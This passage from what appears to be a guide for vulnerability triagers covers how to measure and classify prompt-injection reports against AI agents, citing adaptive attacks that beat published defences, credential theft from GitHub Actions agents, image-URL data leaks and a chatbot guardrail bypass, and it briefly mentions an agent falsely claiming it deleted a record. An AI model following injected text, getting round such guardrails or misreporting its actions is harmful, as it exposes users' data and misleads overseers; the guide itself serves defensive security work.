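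The benchmark is much less informative about auto mode itself. With auto mode off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which left almost nothing for auto mode to prevent. If that average covers the three Claude models in the test, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. A separate test of browser attacks is more favourable to auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing the system card, reports a success rate of 3.7 per cent without the safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them.

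Neither bound covers kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios left out. In August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a malicious website got Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. His result is consistent with the benchmark, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked.

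Willison (2026) first discussed the attack as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the site. He now calls it a "confused environment attack". The label affects which statistics the case belongs in, but the attacker's code still ran on the user's computer. Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. That answer rests on what Anthropic promises about the product, and a triager can't close a similar report by citing the 720 failed attempts.

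### Retesting a fix

A retest should begin with the original payload in the original configuration, first on the old version, if it is still available, and then on the new one. If the attack no longer works on the old version either, the test environment has changed, and the result can't be used to judge the fix.

The number of runs needed to check a fix depends on how often the attack worked before. If it succeeded nine times out of ten and now fails ten times in a row, it has clearly become less effective. If it used to work 10 per cent of the time, ten failures in a row are weak evidence that the fix worked, because they would occur 35 per cent of the time if the fix did nothing. The tester needs 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

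The next step is to try variants that the developers never saw. A developer who has read ten payloads can write a filter that recognises those ten, so the tester should set some aside before sharing the rest. Anthropic describes a retest of this kind with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never been able to access.

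The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The new misses are a reason to retest attacks that failed before the fix as well as those that succeeded, since a tester who repeats only the successful ones can't tell whether the fix lets through attacks that were previously caught.

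After testing the variants, the tester makes adaptive attempts, revising the payload after each failure. The tester should know how the fix works, because a determined attacker may find out. It helps to choose a tester who didn't write the fix and to set the amount of effort in advance, for example two days or 200 attempts. The team should record that figure with the outcome, because a failure to break the fix means little if readers don't know how much effort went into the attempt.

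An automated attack tool can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injection, tested its model with PISmith, an attack tool that learns from its successes. PISmith never received a signal distinguishing better attempts from worse ones, so the paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A triage team whose tool never finds a first success should do the same, or try the tool on an unprotected version to check that it works.

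The last part of the retest checks that ordinary requests still work. For the shared document, the tester should confirm that an employee can still get a summary, ask the assistant to email a file to a colleague, and summarise a security memo that quotes an injection as an example. Rare failures are as easy to miss here as rare attacks. If a new filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of requests, there is a 67 per cent chance that 40 test requests will all go through, but a company that makes 5,000 requests a day would have about 50 blocked.

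The test should also cover recovery. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show why fixed payloads aren't enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported near-zero attack success rates. The team used automated methods that propose a payload, score the result and revise it, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

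| Defence or model | Fixed or weaker attacks | Stronger adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a filter, protecting GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon without outside safeguards | 0% | 13% within 150 queries, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

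Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including ample computing power and, when attacking filters, the score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. An outsider attacking a company's assistant would rarely have that score. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker only a small number of attempts and revealed only whether each had succeeded. PIGuard, which had blocked every fixed attack, still let 28 per cent through. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71 per cent against the same filter with a different test and model, so the figure depends a good deal on who is attacking and what they can see. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found attack success rates of up to 50 per cent on a small open model for defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

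Current models are harder to break, but the pattern persists. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for payloads. When the agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, they broke none of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. The zero-success formula would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3 per cent. When the agents ran on Argon itself, they broke 13 scenarios with the same number of queries, so extra repetition can't explain the difference. The 3 per cent bound held only for attackers of the strength tested.

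The attacks in that experiment aimed at harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test resistance to injected instructions separately from the ability to recognise harm. Argon might well refuse more often if the planted text were an instruction to send a confidential file. Kurakin and colleagues also turned off Google's safeguards outside the model, so 34 per cent isn't the rate for the finished product.

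Automated search doesn't find everything either. Nasr and colleagues gave an automated search and human participants the same subset of scenarios. The search broke 69 per cent of them, and the participants together broke them all. They conclude that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it robust. A retest should therefore try hard to break it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and a triager can accept one as a stopgap without closing the underlying issue.

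### Blocking a string or removing a permission

Blocking the exact sentence in the hidden line stops one payload. A trained filter stops many more, but the attacker can keep rewording. The developer can instead have the application refuse to email anyone outside the company while an outsider's document is in the prompt. Ordinary code then rejects the call whatever the model writes, so no wording will get the file out by email.

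Filters and removed permissions need different tests. For a filter, the tester has to estimate a success rate across many runs and variants. For a removed permission, the tester can bypass the model and send the forbidden call directly to the code that enforces the rule. That code should reject the call every time, and a single acceptance is a bug. The tester then spends most of the remaining effort looking, as the EchoLeak researchers did, for other ways data could leave the system, such as images, web searches or calendar invitations.

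The *AutoDojo* experiments support this preference. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent close to zero, but adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. Ma and colleagues class Progent as a "system-level" defence, but they also include in that group models trained to ignore instructions in data, such as SecAlign, which failed in 96 per cent of Nasr and colleagues' tests. The "system-level" label therefore doesn't show whether code outside the model enforces the limit, which is what matters.

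Willison, agreeing with Rehberger, recommends such limits for coding agents. He would run the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys. An attacker who runs code there has much less to steal and fewer ways to send it out.

Limiting an agent's actions can make it less useful, and the limits work only if the developer can tell which actions the user wanted. Ma and colleagues found that many defences considerably reduced the agent's usefulness, and that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the choice to the content. The employee in the shared-document finding asked for a summary, which doesn't require email, so the developer can withhold the mail tool from that request with little loss of usefulness. If the employee had asked the assistant to do whatever the document required, the developer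 couldn't rule out email in advance and would need a confirmation that shows the recipient and the attachment.

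## What vendors and the CVE Program accept as proof

Suppose the hidden line gets the file to the outsider in four runs out of ten, and the reporter has server logs and clean controls. OpenAI could still pay nothing for the report, because it asks for success in at least half of all attempts. Bounty rules determine what a company will pay for, not whether its product has a vulnerability. The CVE Program has separate rules for what should get an identification number, so a report can qualify under one set of rules but not the other.

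### Five sets of published rules

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers abuse and safety risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. This behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks for plausible and material harm but gives no reproduction rate. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions belong in the separate Security Bug Bounty, and OpenAI staff may move reports between the two programmes.

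Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers injections that take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. It rates them Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click at least once. Triagers also consider how easy the attack is to carry out, which presumably includes how often it works, but Microsoft sets no minimum success rate. It is stricter about attacks that infer a model's training data, which count only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result.

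Microsoft does not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, but it does treat extracting another user's confidential input as one. The OpsTree REMS flaw reveals a system prompt and has a public record with a severity score of 5.3. It would therefore not count as a vulnerability in a Microsoft product.

Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the highest reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's flagship products, and stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door, and in the other, it sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text are content problems, which people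 can report through the products themselves, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, which quotes SecurityWeek.

Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Its policy of 7 May 2026 requires a working proof of concept and enough detail for staff to reproduce the issue, but sets no minimum for how often the proof of concept must succeed. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI, and it directs reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations to a different address. Several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn a single bounty.

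Anthropic's exclusion for auto-accept mode is fairly narrow. When a user turns on "auto-accept-edits", Claude Code can change any file in its working directory, and other software on the machine may then run one of those files. Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. The exclusion does not mention an agent sending data to an outsider, and it does not cover auto mode, which is a different setting.

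Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays for flaws in other companies' products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and the coding tool Cursor. 0DIN's *Program Scope* requires an injection to let the attacker read, write or execute something without authorisation. Rewards range from $1,000 for the least serious read violation to $15,000 for the most serious execution violation. In the shared-document finding, stealing the file is a read violation. The email might also qualify for the higher execution reward, because 0DIN counts actions on third-party systems as execution.

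| Rules | Impact required | Reproduction required | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety programme, March 2026 | A harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information | At least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses without safety or abuse impact |
| Microsoft, AI classification | Another user's data, or privileged actions on their behalf | No stated rate | System-prompt extraction; separate assessment of content issues |
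| Google, AI rewards, October 2025 | A changed account or data, or stolen data | No rate in press accounts | Content issues |
| Anthropic, HackerOne policy, May 2026 | A vulnerability in its infrastructure or code | A working proof of concept | Jailbreaks, and other software running files edited in auto-accept-edits mode |
| 0DIN, application scope | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution | No stated rate | Attacks that change only the model's output |

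None of the five companies pays for an injection just because the model followed it. GitHub's shared-responsibility rule can also exclude an attack when the victim chose to trust the attacker's content.

Bounty rules also limit what a reporter may do to prove a finding. Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary, keep none of the data they collect, and stay out of other people's accounts. The reporter of the shared-document finding can comply by using two accounts of their own, one as the outsider and one as the employee, and putting a marker in a file that contains no real data.

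Companies revise these rules, so a triager should keep a copy of the version in effect when the report arrived. Anthropic promises to judge a vulnerability under the policy in effect when the researcher disclosed it. Some rules are explicitly temporary, such as Anthropic's notice that it is likely to close new reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

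### The case for a 50 per cent threshold

OpenAI gives no reason for its threshold, but a threshold makes triage much less work. An attack that works half the time has only a 3 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so a triager can reject a report after five failures with little risk. If the programme accepted attacks that work 8 per cent of the time, the triager would need 42 failures to be about as sure. At five minutes a run, rejecting 100 worthless reports would then take 4,200 runs and 350 hours, instead of 500 runs and about 42 hours.

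Many triage teams are short of time. In July 2026, more than 700 people registered for a CVE Program forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), some participants had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more. They described long, well-written AI reports that were wrong, and reports that showed no security impact. For many of them, the main bottleneck was now checking reports rather than finding flaws. The forum covered all kinds of software, and its organisers treated their survey as a trial, so the results don't measure the quality of injection reports.

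Older figures from Google are less alarming. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company counted over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a repair or other mitigation. That was similar to the rate across its whole reward programme. Even so, staff have to assess about five reports that lead to no repair or mitigation for each one that does.

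A threshold also discourages people from reporting lucky results. Someone who ran a payload 200 times and saved the one success can't meet it, and the triager can find that out without arguing over a screenshot.

### What the threshold leaves out

The same percentage applies however much damage the attack does. An injection that sends a confidential file in 40 per cent of runs would not meet it, even though one that leaks the title of a calendar entry in 60 per cent would. GitLab fixed its Duo Chat flaw and published a CVE record for it, although the malicious link appeared in about one try in three, a rate that such a threshold can exclude.

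OpenAI's announcement also does not specify how many runs are needed or which requests count. With only a few runs, a result close to 50 per cent will depend partly on chance, as the confidence intervals for small samples show. The choice of requests also affects the result. In the RAG example with a leak rate of 16 per cent, the search retrieved the payload for only 30 per cent of questions, but once retrieved, the payload led to a leak 54 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.90). The same attack would therefore pass the test if the reporter always asked a question that retrieves the payload, but fail if the reporter sampled employees' real questions.

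The argument about cost is weaker for a product that runs on the vendor's servers. If the reporter supplies a session identifier, the triager can check the vendor's logs to see whether the payload caused the leak. One such log is enough to establish that the attack can work, without repeat runs. When the software runs on the reporter's computer, the reporter supplies the log and could have edited it, so repeat runs matter more.

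A 50 per cent rule is therefore a reasonable way to limit bounties but works poorly for deciding what to fix. OpenAI may still reward flaws outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix.

tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that are setting up a programme, suggests asking for a measured rate in place of a fixed threshold. Reporters would supply the payload, the model version and settings, the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a log of one complete success. The guide gives the example of 12 successes in 50 attempts, which the triager can then try to confirm. The Wilson interval for that result is 14 to 37 per cent.

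Twenty attempts is a low minimum for rare attacks. An attack that succeeds 8 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of failing all 20 times. The proposal also leaves triagers with the work of checking low success rates, although they could save the longest tests for the most damaging claims.

The guide also proposes higher payments for attacks that succeed more often. This makes good sense if each success adds harm, as when an attacker steals from 1,000 separate customers. It makes less sense if the attacker wants a single file and can try 100 times. If the tries are independent, an attack that works 8 per cent of the time is then almost certain to get the file, as is one that works 80 per cent of the time.

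### Testing the 8 per cent example

To show why low rates matter, tianpan.co imagines an agent that handles a million tool calls a day and can send money. If a destructive injection works 8 per cent of the time, the guide calculates, it causes 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That is 8 per cent of all the calls, so the calculation assumes that an attacker has reached every one of them. The correct formula is:

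expected successes = runs that process the payload × success rate

| Runs that process the payload each day | Expected transfers per day at 8% | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 57% |
| 100 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 80,000 | over 99.9% |

(The last column assumes independent runs.)

The example also mixes up calls and runs. The 8 per cent rate applies to whole runs, and an agent may make ten calls in one run. A million calls would then be 100,000 runs, with an expected 8,000 transfers even if the payload reached every run.

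The guide's conclusion still holds after the correction. If attackers can get their text into only 100 runs a day, the company can expect eight unauthorised transfers daily, which few companies would tolerate. The number to look for in a report is therefore how many runs an outsider can reach. One person using a public support form might reach hundreds, but someone who has to send an invoice from a known supplier's account might reach only one or two.

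### How the CVE Program decides

The CVE Program leaves most decisions to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations it authorises to assign identification numbers. Many CNAs are software companies that assign numbers for flaws in their own products. A CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists and then whether to assign a number. The rules below are from version 4.0 of the program's handbook, which took effect in August 2024.

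| Rule | Content | For an injection finding |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Behaviour that leads to no security impact should not count as a vulnerability | A rude summary doesn't qualify; new access for an outsider does |
| 4.1.3 | Well-documented or commonly understood non-default changes by an authorised user should not count | Turning off confirmations is not itself a vulnerability |
| 4.1.7 | Getting past a detector should not count unless, for example, the product claims to detect that specific pattern | Rewording a payload until a filter misses it is not enough |
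| 4.2.2 | A CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence, the product is within its scope, and the flaw is or will be public | There is no minimum success rate |
| 4.2.3 | The type of technology must not be the sole basis for the decision | A CNA can't refuse just because the product uses AI |
| 4.4.3 | If a good-faith effort gives no clear answer, the CNA should assign a number | Remaining doubt favours assignment |

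"Should" marks a recommendation and "must" marks an obligation. Only rule 4.2.3 in this table is an obligation, so a CNA can depart from the others if it has a reason.

Vendors can easily apply rule 4.1.3 too broadly. It covers the user's change of setting, but a flaw that appears after that change may still be a vulnerability. Suppose a user turns off confirmations but restricts the agent to one folder. If an outsider's text then makes the agent run a command that reaches another folder, the product has failed to enforce that restriction. Under rule 4.1.4, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, so the triager has to find out what the product's default was.

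Rule 4.1.7 matters because many products now include an injection filter. A tester who finds a sentence that the filter misses has learned something useful to the filter's developers, but has no vulnerability to report unless the vendor claimed to catch that specific pattern. If the sentence also lets an attacker steal a file, the theft is a security impact whether or not the attack passed a filter.

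"Reasonable evidence" in rule 4.2.2 is a matter of judgement. A logged success with matching controls would probably meet it, even at a success rate well below OpenAI's threshold. The CVE Program lists the sufficiency of evidence among the judgements CNAs must make, so the advice to assign when in doubt can cover weak evidence as well as unclear definitions. That advice applies only after a good-faith effort to decide, so a CNA that has received only one screenshot should first ask for the log.

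Rule 4.2.2 also gives two grounds on which a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign a number: the potential for significant harm, and the need for people outside the company to act or assess their risk. The second ground is usually stronger for software that customers install, because they have to update it themselves.

A vendor's refusal isn't final. If the flaw is already public and the responsible CNA declines to assign a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number. For flaws that are not yet public, the reporter has to use the CVE Program's dispute process.

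NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should go to the software around a model rather than the model itself, because problems such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in the answer. Its position makes little difference to the shared-document finding, because the application sent an email that the employee hadn't requested, and the record would name the application either way.

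### The unpublished playbook

By 1 October 2025, the CVE Board's AI Working Group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, according to the board's minutes (CVE Board, 2025). The playbook was meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications and not in the models themselves, much as NVIDIA argues. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

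There is no sign that the CVE Program has published the playbook. It is not among the follow-up actions from the July 2026 forum, but that is weak evidence that the group has dropped it, because the forum was about using AI to find flaws. According to other minutes, the CVE Board considered encouraging stronger evidence, such as proof that a flaw is exploitable, and referred the subject to the same working group. For now, CNAs have to apply the general rules to prompt injection.

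### Three paid reports without a CVE

A case that became public in April 2026 shows how far payment and public disclosure can diverge. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan, with help from Johns Hopkins University, hijacked three AI agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three work with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a repository, for example whenever someone opens a pull request.

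In each attack, an outsider's text in a pull request or issue made the agent collect credentials from the environment it ran in and reveal them through GitHub, for instance in a comment. The outsider could already write the text but couldn't read the credentials, so the attack gave them new access. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically. For Copilot, a user had to assign the issue to the agent, but couldn't see the instructions on the page because they were in a hidden comment.

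All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none had issued a CVE or a public advisory. The companies didn't answer her questions, so we have to infer their reasoning from their replies to Guan and the changes they made.

| Company | Payment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, blocked one command and updated its documentation |
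| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | At first couldn't reproduce the attack; later classed it as a known architectural limitation |

(The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek and Lyons both give the figure.)

Guan's main complaint is that some users deliberately keep old versions of these tools and may never learn that those versions are vulnerable. The Next Web adds that vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE. Rule 4.2.2 recommends assigning a CVE number in this situation because people other than the vendor have to act. The rule applies most clearly to Anthropic's tool, because customers add it to their own workflows and Anthropic rated the flaw critical. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, so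 its customers have less to update, but the potential for significant harm would still be a reason to assign a number.

Anthropic's best defence is its documentation, where it warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. It also recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on outside contributions. Undated guidance from the CVE Program advises against assigning a CVE number when software is exposed to untrusted input only in an unsupported installation. A customer who ignored a clear warning would have such an installation. But according to Lyons, Anthropic updated this part of the documentation in November 2025, after Guan's report. If the warning was new, it didn't protect anyone who had installed the tool earlier and hadn't checked the documentation since.

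GitHub's description of the problem as an architectural limitation is a weaker reason, because the CVE Program's rules say a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. The Next Web defends the companies more generally, saying that injection flaws are more like emergent behaviour of the model than bugs in code, and that no established framework exists for disclosing them. That is partly true, but the credentials were available because developers had put them in the same environment as an agent that read strangers' text and could run commands. Developers can change that without changing the model.

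The published facts make a strong case for a CVE for Anthropic's tool, probably a strong one for Google's, and a more debatable one for Copilot. Since the attacks are now public, anyone could ask a Root to decide. Lyons and SecurityWeek don't mention anyone doing so.

The payments are a poor measure of how serious the flaws were. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays $100 for reports that lead it to document a security risk, and gives flaws in GitHub Actions a lower priority unless they affect its core assets. The policy came after the payment to Guan, so it may not explain the amount, but under rules like these a flaw scored 9.4 could earn that little.

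### Paying for one bypass at a time

Google did include a later finding in an advisory, which had the maximum severity score of 10.0. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on attacks by Elad Meged of the security firm Novee against agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. Meged attacked Google's agent in the configuration that Google recommends for untrusted input, and the agent failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Rule 4.1.3 would not excuse a flaw like this, because the operator had followed the vendor's advice and the product had not applied the setting.

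Anthropic paid Meged for several rounds of findings against Claude Code Action, its agent for automated jobs on GitHub. He says each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he could also tell from it where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without connecting to an outside server or writing anything. Meged considers the payments fair, but he objects that paying for each bypass separately suggests the company has closed the problem when the underlying exposure remains. His employer sells automated security testing, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise what patches miss, though he also credits Anthropic's repairs.

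Vulnerabilities usually count as separate if a developer can fix each one independently. Each bypass had its own fix, so each could count as a separate issue. But according to Meged, the bypasses shared a cause: the software approved a command as safe and later published its output without checking whether the output was safe too. A triager who receives a second bypass of the same kind should pay for it under the programme's rules and also open a separate ticket for the shared cause, which stays open when the latest patch ships.

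## Assigning a class and a severity: procedure and worked cases

After testing, the triager records three judgements. Validity is whether the behaviour is a security problem and, if so, what kind. Severity is how much harm it could do. Confidence is how well the evidence supports the other two.

A screenshot that seems to show the payroll file leaving the company is very weak evidence of a severe leak. Rating it "medium" as a compromise hides both the possible severity and the lack of evidence. An entry such as "high if true, no log yet" records both, so a colleague knows to pull the mail log the same afternoon.

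### From test results to an outcome

Four questions, taken in order, sort a report into one of seven outcomes.

1. Did the event happen? Only a record outside the model can show this. If complete logs show that it didn't, there is no finding. If logs are missing, or the triager can neither reproduce the attack nor explain why, the report is unconfirmed.
2. Did the customer make it possible, by choosing a documented setting that isn't the default or by sharing a file too widely? If the product kept to every restriction still in force, this is a customer misconfiguration.
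3. Did anyone obtain access, or cause an effect, that a rule denied them? If not, the report is a content issue when the harm lies in what the model wrote, a weakness worth hardening when the behaviour could help a later attack, and no finding when the product did what it is meant to do.
4. Does the event also happen without the payload? If so, the cause is an ordinary software or access-control bug. If not, the report is a confirmed vulnerability.

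New evidence can move a report from one outcome to another.

| Current outcome | Evidence that would change it | New outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | Control runs without the payload leak the same file | Ordinary software or access-control bug |
| Access-control bug | The same user can open the document directly, because its owner shared it with everyone | Customer misconfiguration |
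| Customer misconfiguration | The setting was the default, or the product ignored a restriction that was still on | Confirmed vulnerability |
| Weakness worth hardening | A logged action uses the weakness to reach someone else's data | Confirmed vulnerability |
| Content issue | An outsider's text caused the false statement, and people act on it | Confirmed vulnerability |
| Unconfirmed | A server log of one successful run, with its cause established | Usually confirmed vulnerability |
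| No finding | The log turns out to have a gap at the time of the event | Unconfirmed |

An access-control bug is also a vulnerability under the CVE definition. The separate name tells the company which team should repair it.

One logged success with a known cause is enough to assign the class, whether the attack works every time or one time in fifty, because none of the four questions is about the success rate. The rate is used later, to assign the severity.

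The misstated contract summary gives the outsider no new access, so question 3 needs care. If control runs show that the planted text changed the summary, and employees rely on the summary to learn what the contract says, the outsider has gained control over a trusted record. That harms integrity, so the report is a confirmed vulnerability. If the model misread the contract with no planted text in it, the company has a content issue.

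### Four invented cases

| Case | Outcome | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user extracts a system prompt without secrets in 19 of 20 runs | Weakness worth hardening | None or very low | High |
| An outsider's email gets another user's file sent out, without a click, in 3 of 50 runs | Confirmed vulnerability | Serious | High that it works, moderate on how often |
| The assistant returns a forbidden document in 20 of 20 runs, whatever the wording | Access-control bug | Serious | High |
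| An agent claims to have deleted a record, and no log shows a deletion | No finding | None | High, if the log is complete |

In the first case, the vendor has confirmed that the extracted text matches the real prompt. The attack is very reliable (the interval is about 76 to 99 per cent), but the text contains only a role, a tone and a list of topics to avoid. Nobody gained access to anything, and the developer never promised users that the prompt was secret. The company should still note the result, because a developer may later put a password in the prompt. If the prompt already held a password, and the tester showed that it worked, the report would become a confirmed vulnerability.

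In the second case, the outsider emails an employee, who later asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. In 3 of 50 runs, the assistant's answer includes an image whose address contains text from the employee's confidential file, and loading the image sends the file's marker to the test server. None of the 50 control runs leaks anything. Fisher's test gives p = 0.24, which on its own is poor evidence that the email caused the leak. But the server's address appeared only in the email's payload, which shows that the email did cause it.

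The interval for the success rate is about 2 to 16 per cent, so the attack falls well short of OpenAI's 50 per cent rule. It would probably still rate as Critical on Microsoft's scale, because the victim doesn't have to click anything. If the outsider emails 200 employees and each asks for one summary, a success rate of 6 per cent would leak 12 files, and a rate of 2 per cent would leak four.

A tester who finds the third case while experimenting with payloads could easily misreport it as a prompt injection. In the control runs, a plain question returns the document as reliably as the most elaborate instruction, yet the file store denies access when the tester tries to open the document directly from the same account. The search index isn't checking the user's permissions, so the report should go to the team that maintains the index, and a firmer system prompt would be the wrong fix. Checking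 the filter in the search code would have been enough to confirm this, without twenty runs.

For the fourth case, the triager has to check that the log would have recorded a deletion by that account and that the record still exists. If both are true, the triager closes the security report. The agent's false claim may still deserve a ticket elsewhere. If a customer asked the company to erase personal data and the agent said the data was gone, the customer has been misled, and the company may have a legal duty it hasn't met.

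### The Eurostar chatbot

In June 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners reported four flaws in the website chatbot of the train operator Eurostar, and that December it published them as an AI vulnerability. The case is useful because nobody seriously disputes what the testers did, but people disagree about what to call it.

Eurostar's chatbot let customers type free text instead of choosing from a menu (Willing, 2025, *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*). With each new message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server (Hackaday, 2026, *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security*). The server checked only the latest message against its guardrail, the filter for permitted topics. A tester could therefore edit an earlier message in the browser and add a harmless new one, and the model would read both.

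This first flaw let the tester get the model to reveal its system prompt, which was the second flaw. The third was that the page displayed the model's output as live HTML, so the browser would run a script included in a reply. The fourth was that the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages, such as "1" or "hello".

A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the bot "did not have access to other systems" and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Pen Test Partners didn't claim otherwise. It said it had not tried to reach other users' conversations, and it warned that the flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later let the bot handle bookings or personal information, a warning SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported.

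Michael D'Angelo, who writes as mldangelo and works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models with attacks, objected to the word "vulnerability". He wanted to see a crossed security boundary and a demonstrated impact. By that standard, he found one low-severity web bug, in the display of HTML, and considered the rest expected model behaviour and good advice on hardening. He would have changed his mind if the report had shown another customer's chats, a changed booking, a refund, or a script running in a support agent's browser.

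The procedure above gives nearly the same verdicts, with one difference.

| Flaw | Outcome | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail checked only the latest message | Weakness worth hardening | A tool or private data behind the guardrail |
| System prompt extracted | Weakness worth hardening | A working secret in the prompt |
| Model output displayed as live HTML | Ordinary software bug, low severity | The script runs in someone else's session |
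| Server accepted made-up identifiers | Unconfirmed | One session loads another session's conversation |

The guardrail bypass is the hardest of these findings to classify, because the tester got around a control that Eurostar had built. But that control governed what the chatbot would talk about, so bypassing it lets a customer have an off-topic conversation. D'Angelo is right that this by itself harms nobody.

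The script is a real bug regardless of one's view of language models. In the demonstration, it ran only in the browser of the person who had asked for it. Web testers call this self-XSS. XSS, or cross-site scripting, means getting a site to run an attacker's script. D'Angelo points out that HackerOne lists self-XSS as ineligible unless it affects other accounts.

He is a little too quick on the identifiers. He says that the flaw might have let one customer open another's conversation, that nobody showed this, and that Eurostar could tighten the check. That is fair for a published article, but a triager inside Eurostar could have opened two test sessions and tried it, or read the code that loads a conversation. Pen Test Partners had reason to hold back, since by D'Angelo's account such a test was out of scope, but Eurostar had no such limit. If the flaw is unconfirmed, the company has to find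 out whether it is real. The answer also affects how serious the third flaw is. If one customer could plant a script in a conversation and another customer's browser could then load it, two minor bugs would combine into a serious one.

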